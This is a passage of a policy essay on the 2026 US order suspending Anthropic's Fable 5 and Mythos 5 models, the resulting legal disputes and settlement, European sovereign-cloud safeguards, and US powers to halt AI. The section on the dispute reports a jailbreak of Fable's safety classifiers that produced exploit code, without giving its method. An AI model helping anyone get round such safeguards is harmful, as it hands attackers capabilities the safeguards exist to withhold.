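Amazon posted a notice at 9:26 p.m., about half an hour before Willison lost access. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, preserves the text. The notice said that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" and that all other models remained available. A letter to one company had affected Amazon's customers everywhere in about four hours, through an ordinary request from a supplier to its reseller.

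Smaller resellers lost the model too. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify's customers lost the service even if they had no contract with Anthropic.

Amazon would have taken a legal risk by refusing, because export rules also penalise companies that knowingly help others break them. But it remains unknown whether a cloud provider would remove a model on Washington's orders if the developer objected, because in June Anthropic made the request itself and Amazon had raised the initial concern.

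### What made the shutdown easy

Anthropic's older models kept running. The error message that ended Willison's test recommended Opus 4.8. Customers whose software could switch models might have been working again within minutes, with somewhat worse results. Fable had been on sale for less than four days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet. The episode therefore shows little about how a bank or hospital would cope if every Claude model stopped at once.

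Customers also had no copy of either model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when people use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the provider's servers. Anthropic could end everyone's access by rejecting their requests. If it had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people might have downloaded them before the letter came, and Anthropic could not have disabled those copies.

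Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. It is an American company whose executives are subject to US prosecution. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and an open fight with the government could have deterred investors. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, makes this point about the settlement, but it applies equally to the first evening.

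### The dispute over the jailbreak

The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Most of the government's case came from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had previously run the administration's AI policy. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner found the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw Fable, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had then imposed the controls reluctantly, and compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a cyber weapon.

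Anthropic disputed both the danger and the government's handling of it. A source familiar with the company said it got no warning of a national security threat before the 90-minute ultimatum. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its 30 June account, the company acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. But it said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, keeping Fable from China did not stop the Chinese army from getting anything this jailbreak could have given it.

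Officials told Axios that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model on the market and that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from the same abilities. Even a harmless breach could matter to the government if it suggested that a worse one would follow. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had got into this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities.

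The outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, although the public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

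Officials may have had other evidence. The news site Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

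### The two legal grounds in the letter

Just Security had correctly guessed that the letter rested on the Export Control Reform Act. However, as Mayer Brown explains, Commerce cited two other provisions rather than the one about weapons of mass destruction.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security before it has written a permanent rule. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that the section requires, and if not, what entitled him to skip them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published their twelve questions.

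It is also unclear what the controlled technology was. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce did not identify that item. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered the weights of certain models. Mayer Brown thinks the letter may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology.

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick said he feared this, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The fear was reasonable, because Mythos is the kind of tool an intelligence service would want. But the letter went beyond the countries the regulation names and required a license for every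 foreign person in the world, including Canadians.

Commerce could reply that a narrower ban would have been easy to evade. That argument has some force, because Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's own refusal to serve China. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any product that a spy could buy through someone abroad.

Both grounds also require that using a model over the internet count as an export, and the department's own published opinions on cloud services had suggested that it does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users send questions and receive answers but never see its weights or source code.

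The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from ordinary finished software to its source code, and the deemed export rule still excludes the finished software. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is also slow and difficult, more strictly.

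Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. That argument is in tension with the previous one, because it is hard to call a model published when its users have received only its answers, but a lawyer can still make both arguments in the alternative.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control. A ban on sharing the weights has the firmest legal basis, but would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees. A ban on particular dangerous answers is legally arguable, because instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology. Commerce chose a ban on all foreign use, which reaches furthest and has the weakest basis. To defend it, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak for a narrower ban to work.

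Rozenshtein nevertheless called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI commented on the letter's contents a few days later and thought it stood on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, because American courts have treated published computer code as speech.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

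Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to Fable and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion had employees in Canada, so the ban would have affected it even if Anthropic could have checked everyone's nationality.

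Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable was informational material, which IEEPA protects. The second argument might not have helped much, because Commerce relied on export law, which has no such exemption. Legion would also have had to explain how it came to depend so heavily on a model that had been available for less than four days.

No judge ruled on the dispute, because Legion dropped its case after the models returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, reported this on 31 July. In Delhi, Microsoft had likewise restored Nayara's email before a court could rule on the cutoff. Commerce can send another developer the same kind of letter without having to address a ruling against the first.

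### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that first weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts thought this was impossible for any current model, so a settlement would require the government to accept something less.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June. In a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, he let the company give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Because Lutnick approved whole organisations, Anthropic did not have to check each user's nationality.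 He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the system, since it could vet 100 institutions but not the public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. The company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of attempts, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

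According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public, but Anthropic's announcement gives some idea of them. The company promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff support and computing power for their research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to give developers and officials a shared basis for deciding when to act.

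It is hard to say how much of this was a real concession. Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years, and it had said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Instead, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, without promising notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion, was hardly neutral, but its description of the deal as a ceasefire fits those terms well.

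By September Amazon was offering a successor, Fable 5.1, on GovCloud, the part of its cloud reserved for US government agencies and other customers with sensitive work. Anthropic applied extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model was sold, according to AWS (2026).

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day the government partially cleared Mythos, OpenAI released a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners approved by the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI did so at the administration's request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks.

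No public evidence shows that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's. It may not have needed one, because its biggest rival had just lost two models in one evening. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter had told Axios on 13 June. An administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

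Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. OpenAI's compliance was therefore formally voluntary, but a request carries more weight when everyone knows what happened to the last company that refused one.

### Reactions in Europe

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was shut down. They had used it for less than four days and could fall back on Opus 4.8, so the immediate damage was probably modest. The politicians were more worried about a longer cutoff of something their countries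 could not replace.

The Commerce Department treated allies and adversaries alike. European governments had not been accused of anything, and no one in Washington had singled out their hospitals. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, thought it "simply cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would ban Britain from using the best American models.

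The way access returned may have bothered allies more than the shutdown itself. American institutions got Mythos back on 26 June, but foreign members of Project Glasswing, including some that wanted the model to protect their own networks, had to wait. On 30 June, after the export controls were lifted, Anthropic was still working out with the US government when its international partners could have the model again.

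## European safeguards against a cutoff

When Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, European customers could only wait. Since early 2025, European governments, and American companies that want to keep selling to them, have been looking for ways to avoid that position. How well these safeguards would work depends on what Washington orders. An order against one customer, such as the designation of the International Criminal Court, leaves cloud services running for everyone else and gives them a reason to accept that customer's loss of service. An order to stop a service throughout Europe would do far more damage, but the American provider would also have a much stronger reason to fight it.

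### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the public learned that Karim Khan had lost his mailbox, Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. It planned to write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on the American parent and all its subsidiaries. A year later, two Microsoft executives reported in *One year on* that the company had added the promise to those contracts (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026).

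Microsoft has sued Washington before, bringing four cases against the Obama administration, and it helped win a Supreme Court case against the first Trump administration over the rights of immigrant employees. But the promise concerns "cloud operations in Europe", and it is unclear whether that covers closing one official's mailbox or even one customer's tenancy. City hospitals, private companies and the ICC also have no such contract unless Microsoft has separately agreed to one.

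Filing a lawsuit does not suspend an order, so Microsoft has to obey until a judge blocks it or the government grants a license. Executives who wilfully refuse risk prison. In the meantime, the company can ask for an emergency injunction, apply for a license and continue any work that a general license permits. Judges can act within days. In 2020 they blocked the restrictions on TikTok just before these were due to take effect, but the government had announced them weeks ahead. The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, and no judge had ruled on it by the time Commerce withdrew it 18 days later.

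Export controls would be harder to challenge in court than sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies, so Microsoft would have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the Act altogether. Microsoft might well win against an order to cut off all of Europe, but a judge would be much less likely to overrule the President over a single sanctioned customer.

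### The copies of code in Switzerland

Microsoft also promised to arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court ever required it to suspend them. It would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. Fortune quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as saying the company would put these arrangements in place "if we ever find ourselves losing" in court.

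If Microsoft gave a partner its code only after losing a court challenge, the handover could come too late. OFAC and the Commerce Department can order a cutoff without going to court, so a customer might lose its service weeks before Microsoft lost the case. Handing over the code after the order arrived could also be illegal. If OFAC had blocked a ministry, giving a partner the software to serve that ministry would be an indirect service to it, and sanctions orders normally also forbid transactions meant to evade them. A partner that already had the code and an unconditional right to use it would be much safer, but American export rules would still apply to the software, and Commerce could add a license requirement for transferring it again.

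The partner would also need people who could run the code. Microsoft planned to have cloud operations in more than 200 European data centres by 2027, and its ordinary cloud depends on systems that thousands of its engineers maintain. Its best-prepared partner appears to be Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Microsoft has since made a crisis agreement with Delos, which might keep some German ministries working but could not take over all of Microsoft's European business overnight.

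Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, described Microsoft's announcement as appearing to act without solving the real problems. Borghem works for Cleura, a European cloud company that competes with Microsoft, but the criticism is fair if a cutoff comes tomorrow. The promises would be more useful if Washington threatened an order months in advance.

### Clouds that can run on their own

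A sovereign cloud is a cloud service organised so that a foreign government has less power over its data or operation. American companies now sell several versions, with very different owners.

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It has its own login, billing and network systems, and staff living in the EU run it. Amazon says it could keep working with no connection to the rest of the world, and that its European staff have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

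But Amazon owns the German companies behind it. If an order defines US persons as Executive Order 14203 does, those companies must obey it directly. A narrower order could still force Amazon to use its power as owner, because German law lets the owners of a limited company give its managers binding instructions. The managers may refuse to break the law, so their position would be stronger if the EU's blocking statute covered the American order. Amazon's engineering can keep the service running if a cable is cut, but it doesn't protect the service from a lawful instruction from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle.

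Microsoft's ordinary European cloud has less separation. An all-European board oversees it, and staff in Europe approve and monitor engineers' remote access to systems holding customer data. Those measures make secret access harder, but the board cannot exempt the American parent from US law. Microsoft also sells software, including AI models, that customers run on their own servers with no outside connection. Google's equivalent is an "air-gapped" cloud, which never connects to Google or the public internet. The German armed forces' IT company ordered it in 2025.

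European companies own three other services, which run American software under licence. None of the three is a US person. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu in France to offer Microsoft's cloud and office programs, and Delos offers them to the German public sector. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, offers Google's cloud.

| Service | Owner | Operator | Can it run without the US company? | What could stop it |
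|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon staff in the EU | Yes, according to Amazon | An order binding Amazon or its subsidiaries |
| Microsoft's ordinary European cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft does not advertise this | An order binding Microsoft |
| Microsoft's disconnected software | Customer owns the servers | Customer or a partner | Yes | Missing updates or an expired licence |
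| Google's air-gapped cloud | Usually the customer or a partner | Customer or a partner | Yes | Missing updates or an expired licence |
| Bleu and Delos | Orange and Capgemini; SAP | European staff | For a time | Missing Microsoft updates, or secondary sanctions |
| S3NS | Mainly Thales | European staff | For a time | Missing Google updates, or secondary sanctions |

Bleu, Delos and S3NS would probably survive the first day of a general cutoff, because their American suppliers do not control the machines. US sanctions on one of their customers would be more awkward. If a ministry that used Bleu were sanctioned, Microsoft could not knowingly supply Bleu with updates for the ministry's benefit, so it might ask Bleu to drop the ministry. Bleu would then have to choose between the ministry and Microsoft, much as Banca Etica had to choose between the Autistici/Inventati collective and the bank's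 card payments.

### How long a disconnected cloud would last

No provider appears to have published a test in which it ran one of these clouds for months without its American supplier, so any estimate of how long one could run is a guess. Security updates would probably run out first. Microsoft issues them every month, and sometimes customers cannot wait that long. In July 2025 attackers used a newly found flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations within days. An operator without Microsoft's fix would have had to write its own or disconnect the system.

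An isolated network with few users could perhaps run safely for a year or more, but a public-facing service might become too dangerous to run within weeks if somebody found a serious security flaw. Access to the source code helps only if the operator has engineers who know it well enough to change it.

Licences could end sooner than that, depending on the contract. Software that has to renew its permission to run could stop on a fixed date, even if it worked offline until then.

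Hardware would last longest after a cutoff. Cloud companies generally expect a server to work for five or six years, and an operator can repair broken machines with parts from others. The operator could not easily expand, though, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which design most of the main chips in cloud servers, are all American. Amazon's servers also use special cards that Amazon designs and does not sell. A European operator cut off from new chips could keep its existing email and databases running for years, but it would fall behind in AI much sooner.

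### Public bodies that have left

Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* points out that running Microsoft's programs on a European company's servers helps competition but leaves Europe dependent on Microsoft. Some public bodies have therefore replaced Microsoft's programs, as the ICC has largely done for its office work.

The north German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, from Microsoft's software to open-source programs. By December, nearly 80 percent of its workstations outside the tax administration used LibreOffice, a free office package. The rest mostly depended on specialist programs that need Word or Excel. Most of the state's computers still ran Windows.

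Dirk Schrödter, the minister responsible, expected the state to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on the change that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the year's spending in about seven months. The figures probably leave out much of the disruption to employees, some of whom complained of email failures and delays during the move and received an apology from Schrödter. He is the project's leading advocate, so an independent audit would be better evidence of the savings.

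The Austrian armed forces moved about 16,000 workstations to LibreOffice by 2025, mainly to control their own data rather than to save money. In January 2026 the French government told its ministries to replace American video call services with Visio, a state-run program, by 2027. It expected to save €1 million a year for every 100,000 users, which is only €10 per user, so the main justification has to be independence.

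Munich is the usual example of how a switch away from US software can fail long after the technical work is finished. The city moved around 15,000 computers to its own version of the Linux operating system over about a decade, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows at a cost of roughly €50 million. Supporters of open source blamed politics and poor management for the reversal, while critics blamed software that did not work well with other offices' documents.

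If Washington ordered a cutoff, the Schleswig-Holstein mailboxes would keep working because no American company runs them. The state might have more trouble getting future improvements. Many open-source projects keep their code on Microsoft's GitHub, which has almost 25 million European users, according to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel. But developers normally have full copies of the code on their own computers and could resume work elsewhere.

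### European providers' share of the market

These moves have hardly affected the overall market. According to the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not grown since. Three non-European companies, evidently Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold more than 70 percent. European providers' sales still rise as the market grows, but they would have to grow faster than the American companies to reduce Europe's dependence on them.

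Euronews' *Сбой сервисов Microsoft обострил вопрос зависимости Европы от американских IT‑гигантов* (2026), published after a Microsoft outage that November, found that European alternatives were growing but remained far smaller than the American providers. Surveys in which European managers say they plan to leave American clouds are weak evidence of a change, because managers who want independence may still renew their contracts. The evidence is even weaker when a company selling an alternative paid for the survey.

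Governments also continue to approve American clouds for sensitive work. In September 2026, Amazon announced that NATO had cleared its services for information marked NATO Restricted in all member countries, after Spain's cryptology centre assessed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). The clearance covers 15 of Amazon's cloud regions, not only the sovereign one in Brandenburg. Each government must still approve the systems it builds there.

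### French certification

France has the best-known national rules. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud standard. To qualify, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24 percent of it individually and 39 percent together. A 2024 law requires French state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-EU governments, which in practice pushes them towards certified services.

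In December 2025 ANSSI certified S3NS, although its cloud runs on Google's software. The certificate is good evidence that Google cannot log in and switch the service off, but it does not mean that S3NS could keep running indefinitely without Google's updates.

France wanted similar ownership rules in an EU-wide cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, but the drafters dropped them in 2024 after other countries objected. The EU had still not adopted that certificate when the Commission proposed its new law.

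### The EU's draft cloud law

The European Commission published the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic. It would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels with increasingly strict conditions. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the conditions.

Level 1 requires the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its equipment and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. A foreign-controlled provider must also show that its home country does not require it to report undisclosed software flaws to the authorities. That condition matches a Chinese law much more closely than any American one. Nothing in level 1 would prevent a cutoff under American sanctions.

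At Level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must have legal, technical and organisational measures that stop another country from disrupting the service. Its foreign owner must not be able to make it obey foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. Amazon's German companies might struggle to prove they meet these requirements as long as American orders can bind them directly. The outcome would depend largely on whether an auditor accepted untested written safeguards.

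Level 3 requires European control and staff who are EU citizens. The Commission could exempt providers from a particular country, but Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the country must be unable to force cloud companies to disrupt their services. The United States would fail that test on any natural reading of its sanctions law. Bleu, Delos and S3NS might qualify, because level 3 allows American software if the provider audits its security-relevant parts and has a plan for replacing it.

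Level 4 allows no exceptions for foreign-controlled providers. It also requires that no foreign company control the software's development, which seems to rule out the licensed versions of Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A strict auditor might even question Linux, since American companies employ many of the people who maintain it. The annexes don't cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 cloud could still run entirely on American chips.

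Member states would decide which public services need which level. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a 2026 report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, concluded that the draft was more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. The report criticised the draft for allowing the stricter levels only for public services that contribute to "the preservation of public order". The Commission may have chosen that wording because world trade rules let governments restrict foreign bidders to protect public order, but the wording could leave many ordinary public services at level 1.

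The draft's preference for European technology is also mild. Covington notes that public buyers would have to consider a bid's contribution to the European supply chain, but could give it at most about 15 points out of 120. An American bid could make up those points with a lower price or more features.

Members of the European Parliament presented their report on the draft in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) says they want greater control over essential technologies and a stronger European industry. By early December neither the Parliament nor the member states had adopted the law. Most of its rules would apply a year after it enters into force, and the Commission wants highly critical public services moved to sovereign clouds by 2035. Until the rules apply, the law can protect against a cutoff only by encouraging public bodies to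 prepare early.

### Cost, quality and security

A sovereign cloud may be worth its higher price because a ministry cannot quickly replace its email or hospital records. Suppose it adds €2 million a year to a government's costs, and a long cutoff would cost €100 million. The extra spending pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 2 percent and the sovereign cloud would prevent the loss. Nobody can estimate that chance well, which is a reason to protect police, tax and health systems first and leave minor websites with their current providers.

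Public spending could also help European companies grow large enough to lower their prices. They have struggled to do so partly because purchasing rules differ between countries. The draft law might not fix that, since one country could put its hospitals at level 2 and a neighbour at level 3. Covington also warns that public bodies may delay moving to any cloud until they know which level they need.

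Ordinary American clouds usually offer more services than the European alternatives. Amazon opened its sovereign cloud with about 90 services, compared with more than 200 in its ordinary one, and smaller European providers often have even fewer. Customers who need a particular database or AI tool may have to build it themselves, while those who need only email, storage and ordinary servers give up much less.

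Relying on a few large cloud providers has both security benefits and risks. Large providers can afford specialists and spare data centres that small ones cannot. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped move Ukrainian government data to its data centres elsewhere in Europe, beyond the reach of most missiles. When a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre of OVHcloud, a large French provider, in 2021, some customers permanently lost data because their backups were at the same site. But when most of a continent uses three companies, one bad update or one order from Washington can affect thousands of organisations at once.

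A government can cheaply get some protection against a cutoff, without choosing a single "sovereign" provider for everything, by keeping a current copy of its essential data and a basic email system with an independent European host. It would lose convenience in a cutoff but could still pay pensions and respond to emergencies.

### Washington's objections

The US government has been trying to calm European fears and keep the contracts open. In July 2026 the State Department sent embassies talking points against the idea of an American "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The article links the talking points to the international backlash over the administration's control of AI models. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the message as a denial that Washington can remotely switch off American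 technology abroad.

No official in Washington can remotely shut down a data centre in Frankfurt, but the Commerce Department had achieved the same effect as a remote shutdown by letter the month before, and customers care more about the effect than the method. Washington's October decision to let American companies keep supplying the ICC's software is better evidence for the State Department's case, although OFAC can revoke that permission.

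A second instruction followed on 23 November. Rubio told diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act and to raise the subject with their host governments by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. The State Department has not published the memo. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) also reports Rubio's warning that French certification and the draft EU law could shut American companies out of some government contracts.

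Rubio is right about the contracts, since SecNumCloud and levels 3 and 4 of the draft exclude most American-owned providers regardless of their security. The European Parliament Research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the draft discriminatory. Defenders of the draft can answer that a rule about cutoffs has to consider ownership, because ownership determines whose orders a provider must obey.

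Defending the CLOUD Act does not answer that argument, because the Act concerns data rather than cutoffs. Washington would have to limit its own sanctions and export powers to remove the fear of a cutoff, for example by promising allies notice before any cutoff. Neither reported message is known to include such a promise.

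## Could Washington halt AI worldwide through its cloud firms?

Each cutoff so far has affected one customer, one country or, in June 2026, one developer's two newest models. Anthropic withdrew those two models in under five hours because it controlled every copy. If the US government decided that a whole class of AI systems had become dangerous and wanted them all shut down worldwide within days, it would also have to stop other developers' models, on chips in dozens of countries. Some of those chips' owners have no reason to obey Washington.

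### Powers that cover Americans

Sanctions would not reach most American users, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property concerned. Even if OFAC put every foreign user of a model on its sanctions list, an insurance company in Ohio could still run the model on Amazon's servers in Virginia. IEEPA also requires a foreign threat, which would be hard to show if a company in San Francisco had built the dangerous system.

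Government lawyers could look for a foreign interest in the American companies themselves. Courts have interpreted that phrase broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury block an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners. But if Amazon's foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large American company, and the limit Congress wrote would have little effect.

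Export controls have a similar gap. In June, Americans lost access to Anthropic's models only because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that has since learned to check nationality could keep serving Americans after receiving the same letter, which would make the next halt less complete.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does cover Americans. It lets the President give government orders priority over private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. A company that breaks a contract to comply is protected from paying damages. The government could use the Act to reserve a data centre's chips for itself, which would push out other customers, but reserving chips to leave them idle would be an odd use of the power to allocate.

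There is a precedent, though. In 1942 the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close gold mines it considered inessential, so that the miners and their equipment could produce metals that were more useful. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation. A President could argue that idle chips serve national defence better than chips running a dangerous model. Judges would probably be less deferential in peacetime, and most of the 1950 Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

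Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 sounds more drastic, because it allows the government to close or take over wire communication facilities within US jurisdiction if the President proclaims a state or threat of war. No President has tried this on the internet. The law applies much more clearly to cables than to computers, and a data centre can keep computing after its cables are closed. Closing the cables would also cut off banks, hospitals and the officials managing the emergency.

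None of these powers covers everything, so the government would probably combine them, using export controls for foreign users and the Defense Production Act for American ones. It might also ask providers to suspend service voluntarily. Cloud contracts generally let a provider suspend a service that threatens security, and a company that believed the government's warning would not need an order to do so.

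### The tariff ruling

President Trump had used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, in its first major case on the Act's limits in decades, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs (*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). The Act lets the President "regulate" imports, but in the majority's view that word does not include taxing them.

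The ruling does little to protect foreign customers from a cutoff. The majority described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fits an order to stop serving foreigners well. The President may still ban a product under the Act, even though he may not charge a 10 percent duty on it. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissent's complaint that everyone in the case accepted that IEEPA allows "quotas or even total embargoes".

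An order that also covered Americans would have a weaker legal basis. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the government takes a step of great economic and political significance. They wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency laws too. Shutting down a large part of the American technology industry would be such a step, and no statute mentions halting AI. But three of the justices who agreed with the result thought the doctrine unnecessary, so that part of Roberts's opinion does not bind lower courts.

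### How fast a court could stop an order

A company could ask for an emergency ruling within a day. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed less than eight weeks after the seizure. The government kept the mills while it appealed.

The tariffs lasted much longer. Trump announced the worldwide ones on 2 April 2025, and two lower courts found that IEEPA did not authorise them. But courts paused those rulings during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), so importers kept paying for almost eleven months.

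An emergency halt only needs to last days or weeks, so it could succeed even if a court eventually found it illegal. Judges also weigh the public interest before suspending an order, and few would want to immediately restart a system that officials had called catastrophic. At first, the companies' willingness to obey would therefore matter more than the strength of the legal argument. That would help in a real emergency but would be dangerous if officials invented one.

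### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. All five except Meta rent computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and run their models mostly on rented ones, so Washington could stop them by ordering their cloud providers to cut them off, even if they refused to stop.

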